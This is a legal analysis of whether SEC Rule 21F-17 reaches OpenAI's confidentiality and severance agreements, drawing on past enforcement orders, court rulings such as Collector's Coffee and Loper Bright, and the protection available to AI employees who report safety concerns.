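A savings clause, which preserves the right to report to the government, can fail because it is too narrow. BlueLinx let employees file charges but made them waive any monetary award for doing so. J.P. Morgan let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency first. For a few months in 2018, some Brink's contracts let employees disclose trade secrets to the government to report a suspected violation, but not other confidential information. The SEC noted this exception in a footnote but did not treat it as fixing the problem.

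Guggenheim had a broader savings clause in its parent company's code of conduct. It stated that nothing in any company policy or agreement prohibited employees from reporting possible violations to the government, with or without notice. But Guggenheim's own manual still required approval and told staff to follow the stricter policy if the two differed, so an employee who obeyed that instruction would have ignored the savings clause.

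From 2011, D. E. Shaw required new employees to keep confidential information from anyone outside the firm unless the firm authorised disclosure or the law required it. It also made about 400 departing employees declare that they had filed no complaint with any government agency in order to receive deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars. Anyone who had already reported anonymously had to lie, reveal the report or give up the money. The firm later tried to correct its contracts by email.

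In March 2017, after a run of SEC cases against other companies, D. E. Shaw emailed all staff that no employment agreement or policy prevented them from going to regulators without telling the firm. It put similar language in its handbook and code of ethics. But it did not revise the employment agreement until April 2019, and it kept using the old release until June 2023, when the SEC was already investigating. *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023) found that both the agreement and the release violated the rule and imposed a $10 million penalty.

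In September 2023 D. E. Shaw began sending letters to former employees who had joined after the 2017 email and left without signing the revised contract, and to those who had signed a release on or after the date of the email. Former employees who had received the email and never signed a release after it did not get a letter. This suggests that the SEC accepted the email as adequate notice for some people, even though it did not excuse the firm for continuing to use the old wording.

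These two cases weaken OpenAI's public reply that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights. Under the SEC's approach, a policy does not fix a contract that contradicts it, even if the policy states that it overrides every agreement. OpenAI's position would be much stronger if the restrictive contracts themselves contained a complete exception for whistleblowing.

### Testing and redrafting a severance clause

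Suppose a finance manager is leaving an invented company and knows that it counted the same sale twice in figures it gave investors. The company offers her this agreement:

> In return for twelve weeks' pay, you will keep our non-public information and the terms of this agreement secret. You will not criticize the company to anyone. These promises apply unless we agree otherwise in writing or the law compels you to speak. You may answer a government agency's questions or file a complaint with one, but you give up any money that results. If you break any of these promises, you must repay the twelve weeks' pay.

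The sales ledger is non-public information, so she needs written consent to send it to the SEC, as KBR and Brink's employees did. The exception for legal compulsion does not apply, because nobody has ordered her to report. Permission to answer the SEC's questions does not help either, because the SEC does not yet know to ask her anything, and the J.P. Morgan release had the same defect.

Her right to file a complaint looks more useful, but the agreement does not say whether she may attach the ledger or describe its contents. If she guesses wrong, she loses her severance pay. Even if she files safely, she gives up any award, as employees did at BlueLinx and Health Net. Her promise not to criticize the company adds to the risk, although the SEC's precedents are weaker here because the clause does not name regulators.

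The company could keep most of its protection and comply with the rule by writing:

> In return for twelve weeks' pay, you will keep our non-public information and the terms of this agreement secret, and you will not speak ill of the company. None of your promises to us, here or elsewhere, limits what you may tell a government agency about a possible violation of the law. You may contact the agency first, give it documents, including this agreement, and help it investigate. You do not need to ask or tell us at any stage. You may keep any whistleblower award, and we will not reclaim your pay because you reported.

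She can now send the ledger to the SEC, but she still cannot give it to a competitor or a newspaper. The company could add an exception for legally privileged documents. D. E. Shaw's revised contract had one, and the SEC described that revision without criticising it.

The redraft also goes further than Rule 21F-17 requires, because it covers every government agency. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, agreed that Brink's had broken the rule but objected that the commission lacked authority to require such broad wording. Peirce stressed in *A Caution on the Limits of Authority* (2022) that one company's agreement to a broad clause does not oblige others to copy it. An exception for the SEC alone would satisfy the rule, though it could confuse an employee who does not know which agency handles her concern.

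### What OpenAI's exhibits would have to show

The SEC would need complete agreements, including any savings clause, any document that the agreement incorporated and any instruction about which document took priority.

The SEC would also want to know when OpenAI changed each template and whether it told the people who had signed earlier versions. An agreement that OpenAI had stopped using could still support a case, as BlackRock's discontinued agreement did. The number of signers would indicate the scale of the problem, but the whistleblowers' own contracts might not show that number.

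The case could also be more serious if the exhibits showed that a restriction was tied to employees' equity. Employees had a concrete reason to obey at NeuStar, where they could forfeit severance pay, and at Brink's, where they could be charged $75,000. Vested equity could be worth far more to some OpenAI employees. The exhibits would have to show whether OpenAI could cancel that equity if an employee signed and later went to the SEC, not only if someone refused to sign.

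Unlike OpenAI, the companies in these orders either had publicly traded shares (KBR, BlueLinx, NeuStar, BlackRock and Brink's) or were registered with the SEC as broker-dealers or investment advisers (Guggenheim, D. E. Shaw and J.P. Morgan Securities). But the SEC had brought a case in 2023 against a private company, Monolith Resources, as the law firm Seward & Kissel noted.

### Why penalties varied so much

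The largest penalty in these cases was 138 times the smallest. The table lists each penalty with the number of people known to have signed. The last column divides the penalty by that number, which overstates the penalty per signer where the SEC counted only some of the signers, as with Health Net and D. E. Shaw.

| Company and year | Main restriction | Known signers | Penalty | Penalty per known signer |
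|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBR, 2015 | Permission to speak | Not stated | $130,000 | Unknown |
| BlueLinx, 2016 | Notice or permission; award waiver | About 160 | $265,000 | About $1,700 |
| Health Net, 2016 | Award waiver | About 600 | $340,000 | About $570 |
| NeuStar, 2016 | Non-disparagement clause naming the SEC | At least 246 | $180,000 | About $730 |
| BlackRock, 2017 | Award waiver | More than 1,000 | $340,000 | Under $340 |
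| Guggenheim, 2021 | Permission to contact regulators | Not stated | $208,912 | Unknown |
| Brink's, 2022 | Permission to speak; $75,000 charge | About 8,000 to 12,000 | $400,000 | About $33 to $50 |
| D. E. Shaw, 2023 | Permission to speak; declaration of no complaints | About 400 releases | $10 million | About $25,000 |
| J.P. Morgan, 2024 | Secrecy about client accounts | At least 362 | $18 million | About $50,000 |

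The SEC did not explain in these orders how it calculated the amounts. The number of signers clearly did not determine them, and the seriousness of the conduct did not consistently do so either. Brink's lawyers ignored repeated warnings and made the contract harsher, while D. E. Shaw at least tried to inform its staff, yet Brink's paid a small fraction of what D. E. Shaw paid.

Company size does not fully explain the penalties either, since BlackRock was already a very large asset manager when it paid $340,000. The penalties differ most clearly by date. Every penalty in the table before September 2023 was $400,000 or less, and both later ones were at least $10 million. The SEC may have decided, after eight years of publicity about the rule, that small fines were not working. But the later cases involved wealthy, regulated financial firms, so they do not show that the agency would have demanded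 as much from an ordinary employer.

Benjamin Calitri of Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the firm that later represented the OpenAI whistleblowers, offered another explanation in *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC's Enforcement*. He argued that the SEC's finding of a "willful" violation showed that D. E. Shaw had deliberately or recklessly disregarded the rule, which allowed a higher penalty. But the SEC explained in the order that "willfully" meant that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. The agency had also used the word about Guggenheim, which paid $208,912.

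Calitri also argued for a fine on each agreement, which the lawyers later sought against OpenAI. The law sets maximum penalties "for each violation" in three tiers. In 2023, the maximums for a company were $111,614 for an ordinary violation, $558,071 if it involved fraud or deliberate or reckless disregard of a requirement, and $1,116,140 if it also caused substantial losses to others or a significant risk of them. Calitri argued that every restrictive contract was a separate violation because the company had negotiated and signed each one separately. He calculated that Brink's had paid only about $40 for each employee it silenced.

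Under his method, even the lowest tier would allow penalties of up to about $893 million for Brink's 8,000 contracts and about $40 million for J.P. Morgan's 362 releases, more than twice what J.P. Morgan paid. D. E. Shaw's $10 million penalty was about nine times the top-tier maximum for a single violation, so the SEC presumably counted more than one. It did not say how many, and it did not state a rate per contract in any of these orders.

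The SEC could therefore have argued for a fine for each OpenAI agreement, but that would have departed from its practice. If 1,000 people had signed (an invented number), the lowest tier would allow up to about $112 million, over six times the J.P. Morgan penalty. The tiers are maximums, so the SEC could choose a much lower rate. It would also have to consider whether OpenAI would agree to pay. The companies in these cases evidently preferred paying their settlements to a legal fight, but a demand for $100 million would give OpenAI a strong reason to challenge the SEC's reading of the rule in court.

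## Does the rule bind a company whose shares are not publicly traded?

OpenAI could argue in court that Rule 21F-17 does not apply to private companies, but the rule's wording gives that argument little support. The SEC has applied the rule to a private energy company and to a co-founder of a private software company, and a federal judge has held another private company liable under it. OpenAI would have a better chance with the broader argument that Congress never gave the SEC the power to write such a rule. No federal appeals court appears to have decided that question.

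### Why the wording covers private companies

The rule applies to every "person" and does not mention listed shares or public reports. Congress included such a limit in 18 U.S.C. 1514A, the employee protection it passed after the Enron scandal. That statute covers companies that have registered securities or must file reports with the SEC. The SEC could have copied the limit when it adopted the rule in 2011, but it did not.

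People who work at private companies can also have securities violations to report, because the main antifraud provision, Section 10(b) of the Exchange Act, covers shares sold outside a stock exchange. If a founder emails false customer numbers to a venture fund and then sells it shares, an employee who saw the email knows of a possible violation. The fund may depend on that employee more than a stock market investor would, since a private company publishes no audited accounts.

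### Why OpenAI counts as an issuer of securities

The Exchange Act defines an issuer as any person who issues or proposes to issue a security. OpenAI's funding in mid-2024 closely fits the Supreme Court's 1946 test for an investment contract. Investors put money into a single business, the for-profit subsidiary, and hoped to profit from it. The nonprofit controlled that business, so the investors' profits depended on the work of others. OpenAI capped what investors could earn, but the Supreme Court held in 2004 that even a fixed return can satisfy the test.

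Microsoft is a less clear example of a passive investor because it supplied computing power and sold products built on OpenAI's models, which gave it some influence over its own return. But OpenAI had many passive investors, and it needed only one to be an issuer.

Employees held "profit participation units", which entitled them to a share of the subsidiary's future profits. The Exchange Act's list of securities includes participation in a profit-sharing agreement. OpenAI could argue that the units were not securities because staff earned them through work rather than buying them with money. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that a compulsory pension to which workers contributed nothing was not a security. But that pension depended mostly on employers' contributions, while the units had value only if OpenAI did well. Staff had also sold units for cash to outside buyers, who were plainly making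 an investment.

An OpenAI employee could therefore learn that the company had misled its funders, or misled colleagues about the value of their units. The July letter is not known to allege either. A company can break Rule 21F-17 without being an issuer, but OpenAI's status as an issuer is relevant as a reply to the objection that its staff would have had nothing to tell the SEC.

### Monolith Resources

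The closest precedent for a private employer is the case of Monolith Resources, a Nebraska company that makes hydrogen and carbon products. It had 236 employees, according to JD Supra's *Implications of Two Recent SEC Enforcement Actions*. From February 2020 until early March 2023, it gave certain departing staff a separation agreement with what appeared to be a savings clause. The clause stated that nothing in the agreement was "intended to limit in any way" their right to file a charge or claim with a federal, state or local agency.

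Another passage, quoted by The National Law Review, let former employees participate in an agency's action but required them to give up "the right to recover money damages" or other individual relief that the agency awarded. This meant they could report fraud to the SEC without being able to collect an award for it.

The SEC (2023) concluded that the waiver impeded reports because it removed a financial incentive that Congress had created. According to LexBlog, the agency knew of no attempt by Monolith to enforce it. The SEC announced no finding that the waiver had stopped anyone from reporting, and it did not accuse Monolith of deceiving investors.

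Monolith paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The law firm Willkie counted 22 agreements at issue, so the penalty was about $10,200 per agreement, at least 30 times what BlackRock had paid per signer for a similar waiver. The SEC said the amount already reflected Monolith's corrective steps. The company had told former employees, or made reasonable efforts to tell them, that the old agreements did not limit their right to an award. According to Holland & Knight (2023), it also rewrote the clause so that nothing in the agreement would "bar or impede" a person from seeking or receiving an award from any government agency.

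The SEC put the words "Privately Held" in the headline of its announcement of the Monolith order. Jason Burt, who led its Denver office, warned that "both private and public companies" must avoid separation agreements that discourage staff from contacting the agency. Ten months later, the OpenAI whistleblowers' lawyers alleged the same kind of waiver at another private company. If OpenAI's agreements contained one, the SEC could use nearly the same reasoning as in the Monolith order. But because Monolith settled, the SEC never had to defend that reasoning before a judge.

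### David Hansen and NS8

The word "person" also covers individual executives. In April 2022 the SEC penalized David Hansen, a co-founder of NS8, a private company that sold fraud-prevention software. An NS8 employee believed the company was overstating its number of paying customers and using the false data in communications with investors. He sent a tip to the SEC and then took his concerns to Hansen, warning that unless NS8 corrected the data, he would tell its customers, investors and anyone else with an interest.

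Hansen suggested that the employee speak to his supervisor or the chief executive, and later called the chief executive himself. The SEC (2022) found that Hansen and the chief executive then removed the employee's access to NS8's computer systems. Hansen used an administrator account to get into the employee's work computer, and left the computer and its password in the chief executive's office. The chief executive fired the employee later that week. Hansen agreed to pay $97,523 without admitting or denying that he had willfully violated Rule 21F-17.

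The employee's concerns proved justified when NS8's chief executive pleaded guilty to securities fraud and admitted using false financial data to raise more than $123 million, of which he personally received about $17.5 million, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Debevoise & Plimpton Discusses SEC Enforcement Action Highlighting Whistleblower-Related Rules* (2022). The case shows that a private company can do investors serious harm before it files any public reports.

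Commissioner Hester Peirce voted against the settlement. In *Statement in the Matter of David Hansen* (Peirce, 2022), she complained that the SEC had not explained what Hansen did to hinder the employee from contacting the agency. The employee had already sent his tip, and the SEC did not find that Hansen knew about it. She argued that losing access to company data might limit what the employee could tell the SEC but would not stop him from contacting it. She also worried about companies that restrict access to sensitive data for good security reasons, especially when an employee has threatened to publish it.

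Peirce's dissent did not object that NS8 was a private company. It matters to OpenAI because she relied on a dictionary definition of "impede" as putting obstacles in the way. A clause that requires the company's consent easily fits that definition, but an award waiver fits less well because the employee can still speak and loses only the prospect of payment. Although the SEC has repeatedly penalized award waivers in settled orders, a judge who shared Peirce's narrower view might not accept that such a waiver impedes anyone.

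### The Collector's Coffee case

Only one of these disputes produced a court ruling. Collector's Coffee began in 2007 as a plan for coffee houses where people could trade rare collectibles, and later for a website. According to Marrero (2025), in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc. et al*, the company raised nearly $30 million from about 200 investors by selling convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. There was no evidence that it ever earned revenue. Its founder, Mykalai Kontilai, spent millions of dollars of investors' money on himself.

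When some investors complained in 2015, the company bought back their shares for $50,015. In return, they promised not to contact government agencies or enforcement bodies to prompt an investigation. Two other investors sued for fraud in Nevada in 2017, and the company settled by promising to return their $1.5 million. These investors had to confirm that they had not communicated with the SEC or any other regulator about the matter and would not initiate contact, though they could still respond to a subpoena.

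The settlement had the effect the rule aims to prevent. After the Nevada lawsuit attracted the SEC's attention, its staff approached the two investors, who cited the agreement and refused to answer questions voluntarily. They cooperated only after the SEC subpoenaed them. Collector's Coffee and Kontilai then sued them for breaking the agreement and told other investors they had done so. A court eventually dismissed the new suit because the company had failed to serve it on the two men.

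The SEC sued Collector's Coffee and Kontilai in May 2019. Most of its claims concerned fraud, but one relied on Rule 21F-17. The defendants answered that claim with four arguments:

- A legal privilege for conduct in litigation protected their lawsuit against the investors.
- The SEC had exceeded its authority when it made the rule.
- The rule violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.
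- The rule did not apply because none of the investors had ever been an employee.

Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein rejected the first argument in May 2021, finding that no court had used such a privilege to block a federal claim. In July 2021, Judge Victor Marrero held that the SEC had properly used its power to make rules and that the rule did not violate the First Amendment. He also held that the rule protects investors as well as employees.

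In November 2021, Marrero found the defendants liable without a trial, since the facts were undisputed. He reasoned that the agreements expressly prevented investors from communicating with the SEC, and that the defendants had "actually sued to prevent such communications" and publicized the lawsuit to discourage others. He had no doubt that these were actions to impede, particularly because the rule names enforcing a confidentiality agreement as an example.

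The arguments Marrero listed did not include a claim that private companies fall outside the rule. He applied the rule to one without discussing the point, so the ruling is a good example of the rule's reach but doesn't address an objection OpenAI might raise. The facts were also much worse than those alleged against OpenAI. Collector's Coffee named the SEC in a contract and sued people who had talked to the agency, while the OpenAI whistleblowers complained about the terms of their contracts.

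Later rulings left the finding in place and may have strengthened it. In December 2023 a jury found both defendants liable on the four fraud claims. In March 2025, while calculating how much they should repay, Marrero wrote that the 2015 and 2017 agreements had both violated Rule 21F-17 because they barred investors from contacting regulators. The company had sued only over the 2017 agreement, so he evidently considered the 2015 clause unlawful even though nobody had sued over it. That supports the SEC's view that a contract alone can break the rule. But he made the remark in passing, and the 2015 clause expressly covered government agencies.

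The *Final Judgment* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York permanently bars the company and Kontilai from violating Rule 21F-17 again. It also orders them to repay about $21.9 million plus interest and imposes penalties of $24.6 million on the company and $23.3 million on Kontilai. The judgment gives no separate figure for the breach of Rule 21F-17, so it offers little guidance on what such a breach would cost OpenAI.

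Kontilai appealed in April 2025, after Marrero refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jackie Robinson Memorabilia Fraud Rulings Teed Up for Appeal* (2025). No decision appears to be public. A decision might not settle whether the rule is valid, because the appeals court could rule on the fraud claims and the sums Kontilai owes without addressing that question.

### Does the rule go further than the statute?

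Keith Bishop, a corporate lawyer at Allen Matkins, has made the fullest case against the rule. Section 21F sets up awards, protects whistleblowers' identities and forbids employers to retaliate. But as Bishop pointed out in The National Law Review, Congress did not directly forbid anyone to impede communication with the SEC; only the rule does.

Congress let the SEC make rules "necessary or appropriate to implement the provisions of this section", as long as they are consistent with the section's purposes. Bishop reads this as permission only to carry out what Congress enacted, and he reads the reference to purposes only as a limit on the SEC's power. In his view, the SEC instead started from the general purpose of encouraging people to report and created a new prohibition to serve it.

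In *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, Bishop (2024) called the rule "outrageously broad". He gives the example of an airline that delays a whistleblower's flight to a meeting with SEC staff. Read literally, the rule might make the airline liable, even though it has never employed the whistleblower or sold them a security.

The SEC could answer that airlines do not delay flights in order to impede whistleblowers, but that would make a company's purpose part of the test. An employer that had copied an old confidentiality clause from a template could then say that it had no such purpose either. The SEC's cases against unenforced contracts are easier to defend if purpose does not matter, but the airline example is awkward under that reading.

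But a good reply to Bishop's main argument is that a provision Congress enacted may achieve little if a private contract can cancel it. Congress told the SEC to pay awards to whistleblowers, so banning contracts that make employees give up those awards looks like a way to implement that provision. Congress also gave whistleblowers the right to file anonymously through a lawyer, which a consent clause defeats.

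The reply is stronger for some of the OpenAI allegations than for others. Award waivers and consent clauses conflict directly with what Congress provided. A general promise not to disparage the company is further from the text of Section 21F, so the SEC would have to rely more on the statute's broad aim of encouraging reports. Bishop's objection is also weaker against OpenAI than against an airline, because the whistleblowers complained about an employer's contracts with its own staff, and Congress regulated that relationship in the retaliation provision.

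### How *Loper Bright* changed the argument

For 40 years, federal courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case. If a statute was ambiguous, a court had to accept any reasonable interpretation adopted by the agency in charge of it, even if the judges would have chosen another. The Supreme Court ended the practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, three days before the date on the July letter from the OpenAI whistleblowers' lawyers. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

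Marrero upheld Rule 21F-17 in 2021, when *Chevron* was still the law. A company that challenged the rule today could ask a judge to consider the SEC's authority afresh, without giving special weight to the agency's view.

The rule could still survive *Loper Bright*. The Supreme Court recognized that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, and it cited the word "appropriate", which appears in Section 21F, as a sign of this. A judge then has to decide the limits of that discretion and whether the agency stayed within them. OpenAI would argue that a power to implement awards and protections against retaliation does not include banning contract terms, and the SEC would argue that the ban protects both.

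The Supreme Court's decision in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) supports arguments on both sides. The Court refused to follow another SEC whistleblower rule, which protected people from retaliation even if they had complained only inside their company, because the rule contradicted the statute's definition of a whistleblower. But the Court also said the law's core objective was to motivate people who know of violations to tell the SEC. A contract that discourages them from doing so works against that objective, and Section 21F contains no definition that Rule 21F-17 plainly contradicts.

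Two appeals court decisions from 2026 show how judges now treat the SEC's interpretations. The first, *U.S. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n v. Amah* (2026), came from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from Marrero's court. Evarist Amah had lost a case about misleading investors, partly because the trial judge accepted the SEC's view of who counts as an investment adviser. On appeal, the SEC again cited its earlier interpretation and offered no other defense of it. In February the appeals court set aside that part of the judgment and sent the question back to the trial judge. It left the fraud findings in place and noted that an independent reading might lead to the SEC's answer.

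A Law360 analysis called the decision an early and significant look at how *Loper Bright* may affect the SEC's lawsuits. The decision is a limited guide to Rule 21F-17 because the court issued it as a summary order, which does not bind later panels, and because the dispute concerned the meaning of a statutory term. The SEC made Rule 21F-17 under express rulemaking power, which gives the agency more grounds to defend the rule.

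The other decision concerned Rule 21F-4, which the SEC adopted alongside Rule 21F-17. Under Rule 21F-4, a submission is not "voluntary" if the SEC asks first. A whistleblower known as John Doe had told the news media about misconduct at a large company, and the SEC contacted him before he submitted anything to the agency. It used his information in a successful case but denied him an award because of the rule. Stephen Kohn, who represents the OpenAI whistleblowers, argued Doe's appeal, challenging one of the SEC's 2011 whistleblower rules while his firm relied on another against OpenAI.

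The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had put the case on hold in 2023 to wait for *Loper Bright*. In April, Rogers (2026) wrote for the court in *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* that judges must use independent judgment in deciding whether an agency has acted within its authority. But she rejected Doe's challenge to the rule, finding nothing in the statute that required the SEC to treat a disclosure to the media like a report to a government body. The court also ordered the SEC to reconsider whether Doe deserved an exemption. In June it refused to rehear the case, and in August Doe asked the Supreme Court for more time to seek review.

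The *Doe* decision is somewhat encouraging for the SEC, since one of its whistleblower rules survived under the new approach. But that rule defined a word that Congress had used, whereas Section 21F contains no prohibition using the word "impede" that the SEC could define. Other SEC rules have also survived. *Court Says Insider Trading Rules Unscathed By Loper Bright* (Santoni, 2025) reports that a Pennsylvania federal court held that *Loper Bright* had not undermined the rules against insider trading. *DC Circ. Decision Reaffirms SEC Authority Post-Loper Bright* (Sommers, Feith and Archer, 2025) describes a similar result for rules on stock exchange fees and price increments.

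More such disputes are likely. Jenner & Block's client alert, *Latest Supreme Court Term Presents New Challenges for SEC*, described growing challenges to the agency's authority and predicted that they would continue. A court that read Section 21F strictly could limit it to awards, confidentiality and retaliation.

### Why the point remains open

None of the existing decisions would bind a court that heard a case against OpenAI. The orders against Monolith and Hansen were settlements, so no judge examined the SEC's legal reasoning. In her statement on Brink's, Peirce warned the SEC against using settlements to obtain compliance with requirements it has no power to impose. Marrero's ruling carries more weight because the defendants contested the case, but one trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same court.

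If the SEC sued OpenAI in San Francisco, where the company is based, any appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit. If the SEC instead issued its own order after a contested administrative proceeding, OpenAI could seek review in either the Ninth Circuit or the D.C. Circuit. A Second Circuit ruling in Kontilai's appeal would be persuasive but not binding in either court.

Administrative proceedings have become riskier for the SEC. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks penalties, so the agency cannot impose those penalties through its own judges. It is unclear whether the same reasoning covers Rule 21F-17, because impeding a report is not a form of fraud. If the SEC did bring an administrative case, OpenAI would need to challenge the rule's validity from the start. Doe lost one of his arguments about the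 statute because he had not raised it before the commission.

A company also has little reason to challenge the rule in court. Monolith settled its case for $225,000, probably less than the cost of litigating a federal case through appeal. A public fight over the right to discourage whistleblowers would also embarrass almost any employer. The SEC has reason to settle too, because a loss on appeal could put every later case under the rule in doubt.

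## Which AI concerns and disclosures does securities law leave unprotected?

Even if courts hold that Rule 21F-17 binds a private company such as OpenAI, the rule covers only reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. Much of what worries AI employees falls outside it. An engineer who finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon has found a danger to the public that the SEC may be unable to act on.

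### When a safety problem is also a securities problem

Securities law prohibits companies from deceiving investors, but it does not require them to build safe products. When a model is dangerous, the SEC is therefore mainly concerned with what the company has told investors about it.

The SEC's main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, bans false statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Suppose an AI developer tells a venture fund that its model refused every request for help with biological weapons, when its testers had recorded dozens of failures. That claim could well be material, since such failures can delay a launch or lead to lawsuits. If the developer had said only that it takes safety seriously, a court would probably find the statement too vague to be false.

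Securities law is harder to apply when a company says nothing about a risk. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that bans misleading statements. A company still cannot tell half the truth, for example by listing the safety tests a model passed and leaving out the ones it failed. But if it tells investors nothing about testing, an employee who knows of a failed test will struggle to identify a statement that the failure makes misleading. Oddly, employees of a developer with detailed public safety commitments therefore have more to report to the SEC than employees of a secretive one.

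### Contracts that silence every kind of report

Despite this limit, Rule 21F-17 still seems relevant to AI safety, as the July letter implied, because a contract that bans all disclosure of confidential information deters reports on every subject.

An engineer with the records of a failed safety test may not know what the finance team told investors, so she cannot tell whether the records are evidence of fraud. If she believes her contract forbids her to show them to anyone, she may never ask a lawyer or regulator who could determine whether they are. The SEC then loses a report that the rule does cover. The public may also lose a warning, because the records that would show investors were deceived would also show the danger.

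The argument supports enforcing the rule against AI companies, but it does not widen the rule. A company that exempts only reports to the SEC can still keep its staff silent about everything else. An employee who read that exemption might even become more cautious about reporting elsewhere, because the contract would explicitly permit only reports to the SEC.

### Telling a journalist before telling the SEC

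The SEC rule in the eCFR protects only contact with SEC staff, so a company may forbid leaks to the press. The SEC's award program also favors people who come to the agency first, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that preference twice in 2026.

The more recent case concerned a man who had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme. In September the court upheld the SEC's decision to deny him an award because he gave the agency the same information only when its investigation was well under way, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*. Jones (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Sets Harmful Precedent for Media-First Whistleblowers*, recounted that the journalist had helped bring the evidence to federal investigators and that an SEC official had urged the journalist to tell the man to file a complaint. By her account, the court split 2–1, and the majority found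 that the man's own submission had not contributed to the enforcement action, even though his disclosure to the journalist had started the investigation.

Jones, who has fought her own whistleblower case against the state of Florida, objected that many employees do not know the official procedure. She quoted Stephen Kohn, the lawyer for the OpenAI whistleblowers, who warned that the decision would discourage people from going to the media. Kohn chairs the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that had already asked the Eleventh Circuit to protect awards for people who go to the press first. According to the center's *The Importance of NWC's Amicus Brief in Doe v. SEC*, the SEC's position is that a whistleblower's form can earn an award if it prompts an investigation, but not if the whistleblower files it after a news story has already prompted one.

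The other decision was April's *John Doe v. SEC*, in which the agency had contacted the whistleblower before he filed. Rogers explained that a whistleblower may talk to the press as long as the same information also reaches the SEC, or certain other authorities, before they ask for it. Those authorities include Congress, other federal bodies, state attorneys general and self-regulatory organizations, but not the news media, because they have no formal arrangement for passing information to the SEC.

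An AI employee who gives evidence of investor fraud to a congressional committee first can still qualify for an award if she later files with the SEC. If she gives it to a newspaper first, she has to file before an SEC investigator reads the article and calls her. Doe argued that this penalized speech to the press and violated the First Amendment. Rogers answered that the SEC had refused Doe an award because he didn't tell the agency in time, and that he could have told the press and the SEC at once.

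These decisions were about award money and left open whether an employer may sue someone for talking to a reporter. A federal judge in Illinois considered that question in August 2025. UL, a product-testing company, had sued a whistleblower for breaching the confidentiality terms of his employment agreements, and he argued that enforcing them would violate public policy. Judge Andrea Wood acknowledged that whistleblowers may have some protection when they breach such terms. But she found that giving confidential corporate information to the media did not count as protected reporting under federal or state law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025).

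The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had taken a similar view of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees. According to the Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group, the court reasoned that Congress could have listed the media among the permitted recipients of a report if it had wanted to. An OpenAI employee who leaks to a newspaper would therefore get little protection from either body of case law.

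### Retaliation and *Digital Realty v. Somers*

Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, which owns data centers, alleged that the company fired him after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not told the SEC. When he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, the company argued that he was not a whistleblower, because the Act defines one as a person who provides information "to the Commission".

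In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Somers's internal complaint did not qualify him for protection under the Dodd-Frank Act, because Congress's definition of "whistleblower" requires a report to the SEC and covers the whole section, including retaliation claims. Somers had reason to expect otherwise. Both the SEC's rule and the Ninth Circuit treated an internal complaint as enough, and the Act's list of protected conduct includes disclosures that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires or protects, some of which are made inside a company.

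After *Digital Realty*, an employee who has complained only to a manager, a company hotline or the board cannot sue under Dodd-Frank, however serious the fraud. The SEC changed its rule in 2020 to match the decision, and now requires the employee to have written to the agency before the retaliation. The employee must reasonably believe that the information relates to a possible securities violation, but does not have to be right.

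The Court also said that people who have reported to the SEC can have a claim if their employer punishes them for telling someone else, such as a supervisor. This helps employees of private companies less, because the disclosure to the supervisor must itself be one that Sarbanes-Oxley or another securities law requires or protects, and Sarbanes-Oxley's protection for employees applies mainly to publicly traded companies. An employee of a private AI developer would have a safer claim if she could show that the company fired her for reporting to the SEC. That is hard to prove if she reported anonymously and her managers did not know.

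### Can an employee sue over the contract itself?

An SEC order can lead a company to fix an unlawful clause in its contracts, but any fine goes to the government. Someone who kept quiet for years because of the clause receives no money from the order unless they later earn an award for reporting it.

An employee probably cannot sue an employer for breaking the rule. Its text does not mention private lawsuits, and in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court held that a regulation cannot create a right to sue that Congress did not create. Section 21F lets employees sue over retaliation but has no similar provision for restrictive contracts. A judge would likely infer that Congress left enforcement against such contracts to the SEC.

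The employee has a better argument if the company sues first. Section 29(b) of the Exchange Act voids a party's rights under a contract it made in violation of the Act or any rule under it. In 1970 the Supreme Court read this to mean that the innocent party can choose to void the contract. If OpenAI sued a former employee for sending documents to the SEC, she could argue that the company had no right to enforce the clause.

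Using Section 29(b) to cancel an agreement in advance would be more difficult. Lower courts have allowed some suits to cancel contracts under it, but the employee would have to persuade a judge that an unenforced clause breaches Rule 21F-17. She would have little beyond the SEC's settled orders to support her. Even if she won, the judge might strike only the part that restricts reports to the SEC, and the rest of the clause would still bar her from speaking to anyone else.

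### An engineer who reports false safety claims to investors

An engineer at a private AI developer might find in tests that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon in 12 of 200 attempts, then see a funding-round presentation that gives the figure as zero. She can report the presentation to the SEC as a possible fraud on investors, with her test records as evidence. A clause requiring her to get the company's consent first would breach Rule 21F-17 on the SEC's reading.

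An employee can sue under Dodd-Frank if the company fires her for writing to the SEC, but she must have written before she was fired. If she complains only to her manager and he fires her that afternoon, a report to the SEC the next morning comes too late for that claim.

She could still seek an award, because the SEC gives people who report internally 120 days to bring it the same information. In *Jane Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled against a woman who had filed an internal complaint but had not reported directly to the agency. The court found that the SEC had acted within its discretion when it refused to exempt her from the 120-day rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower Who Reported Internally Loses Bid for SEC Award* (2026).

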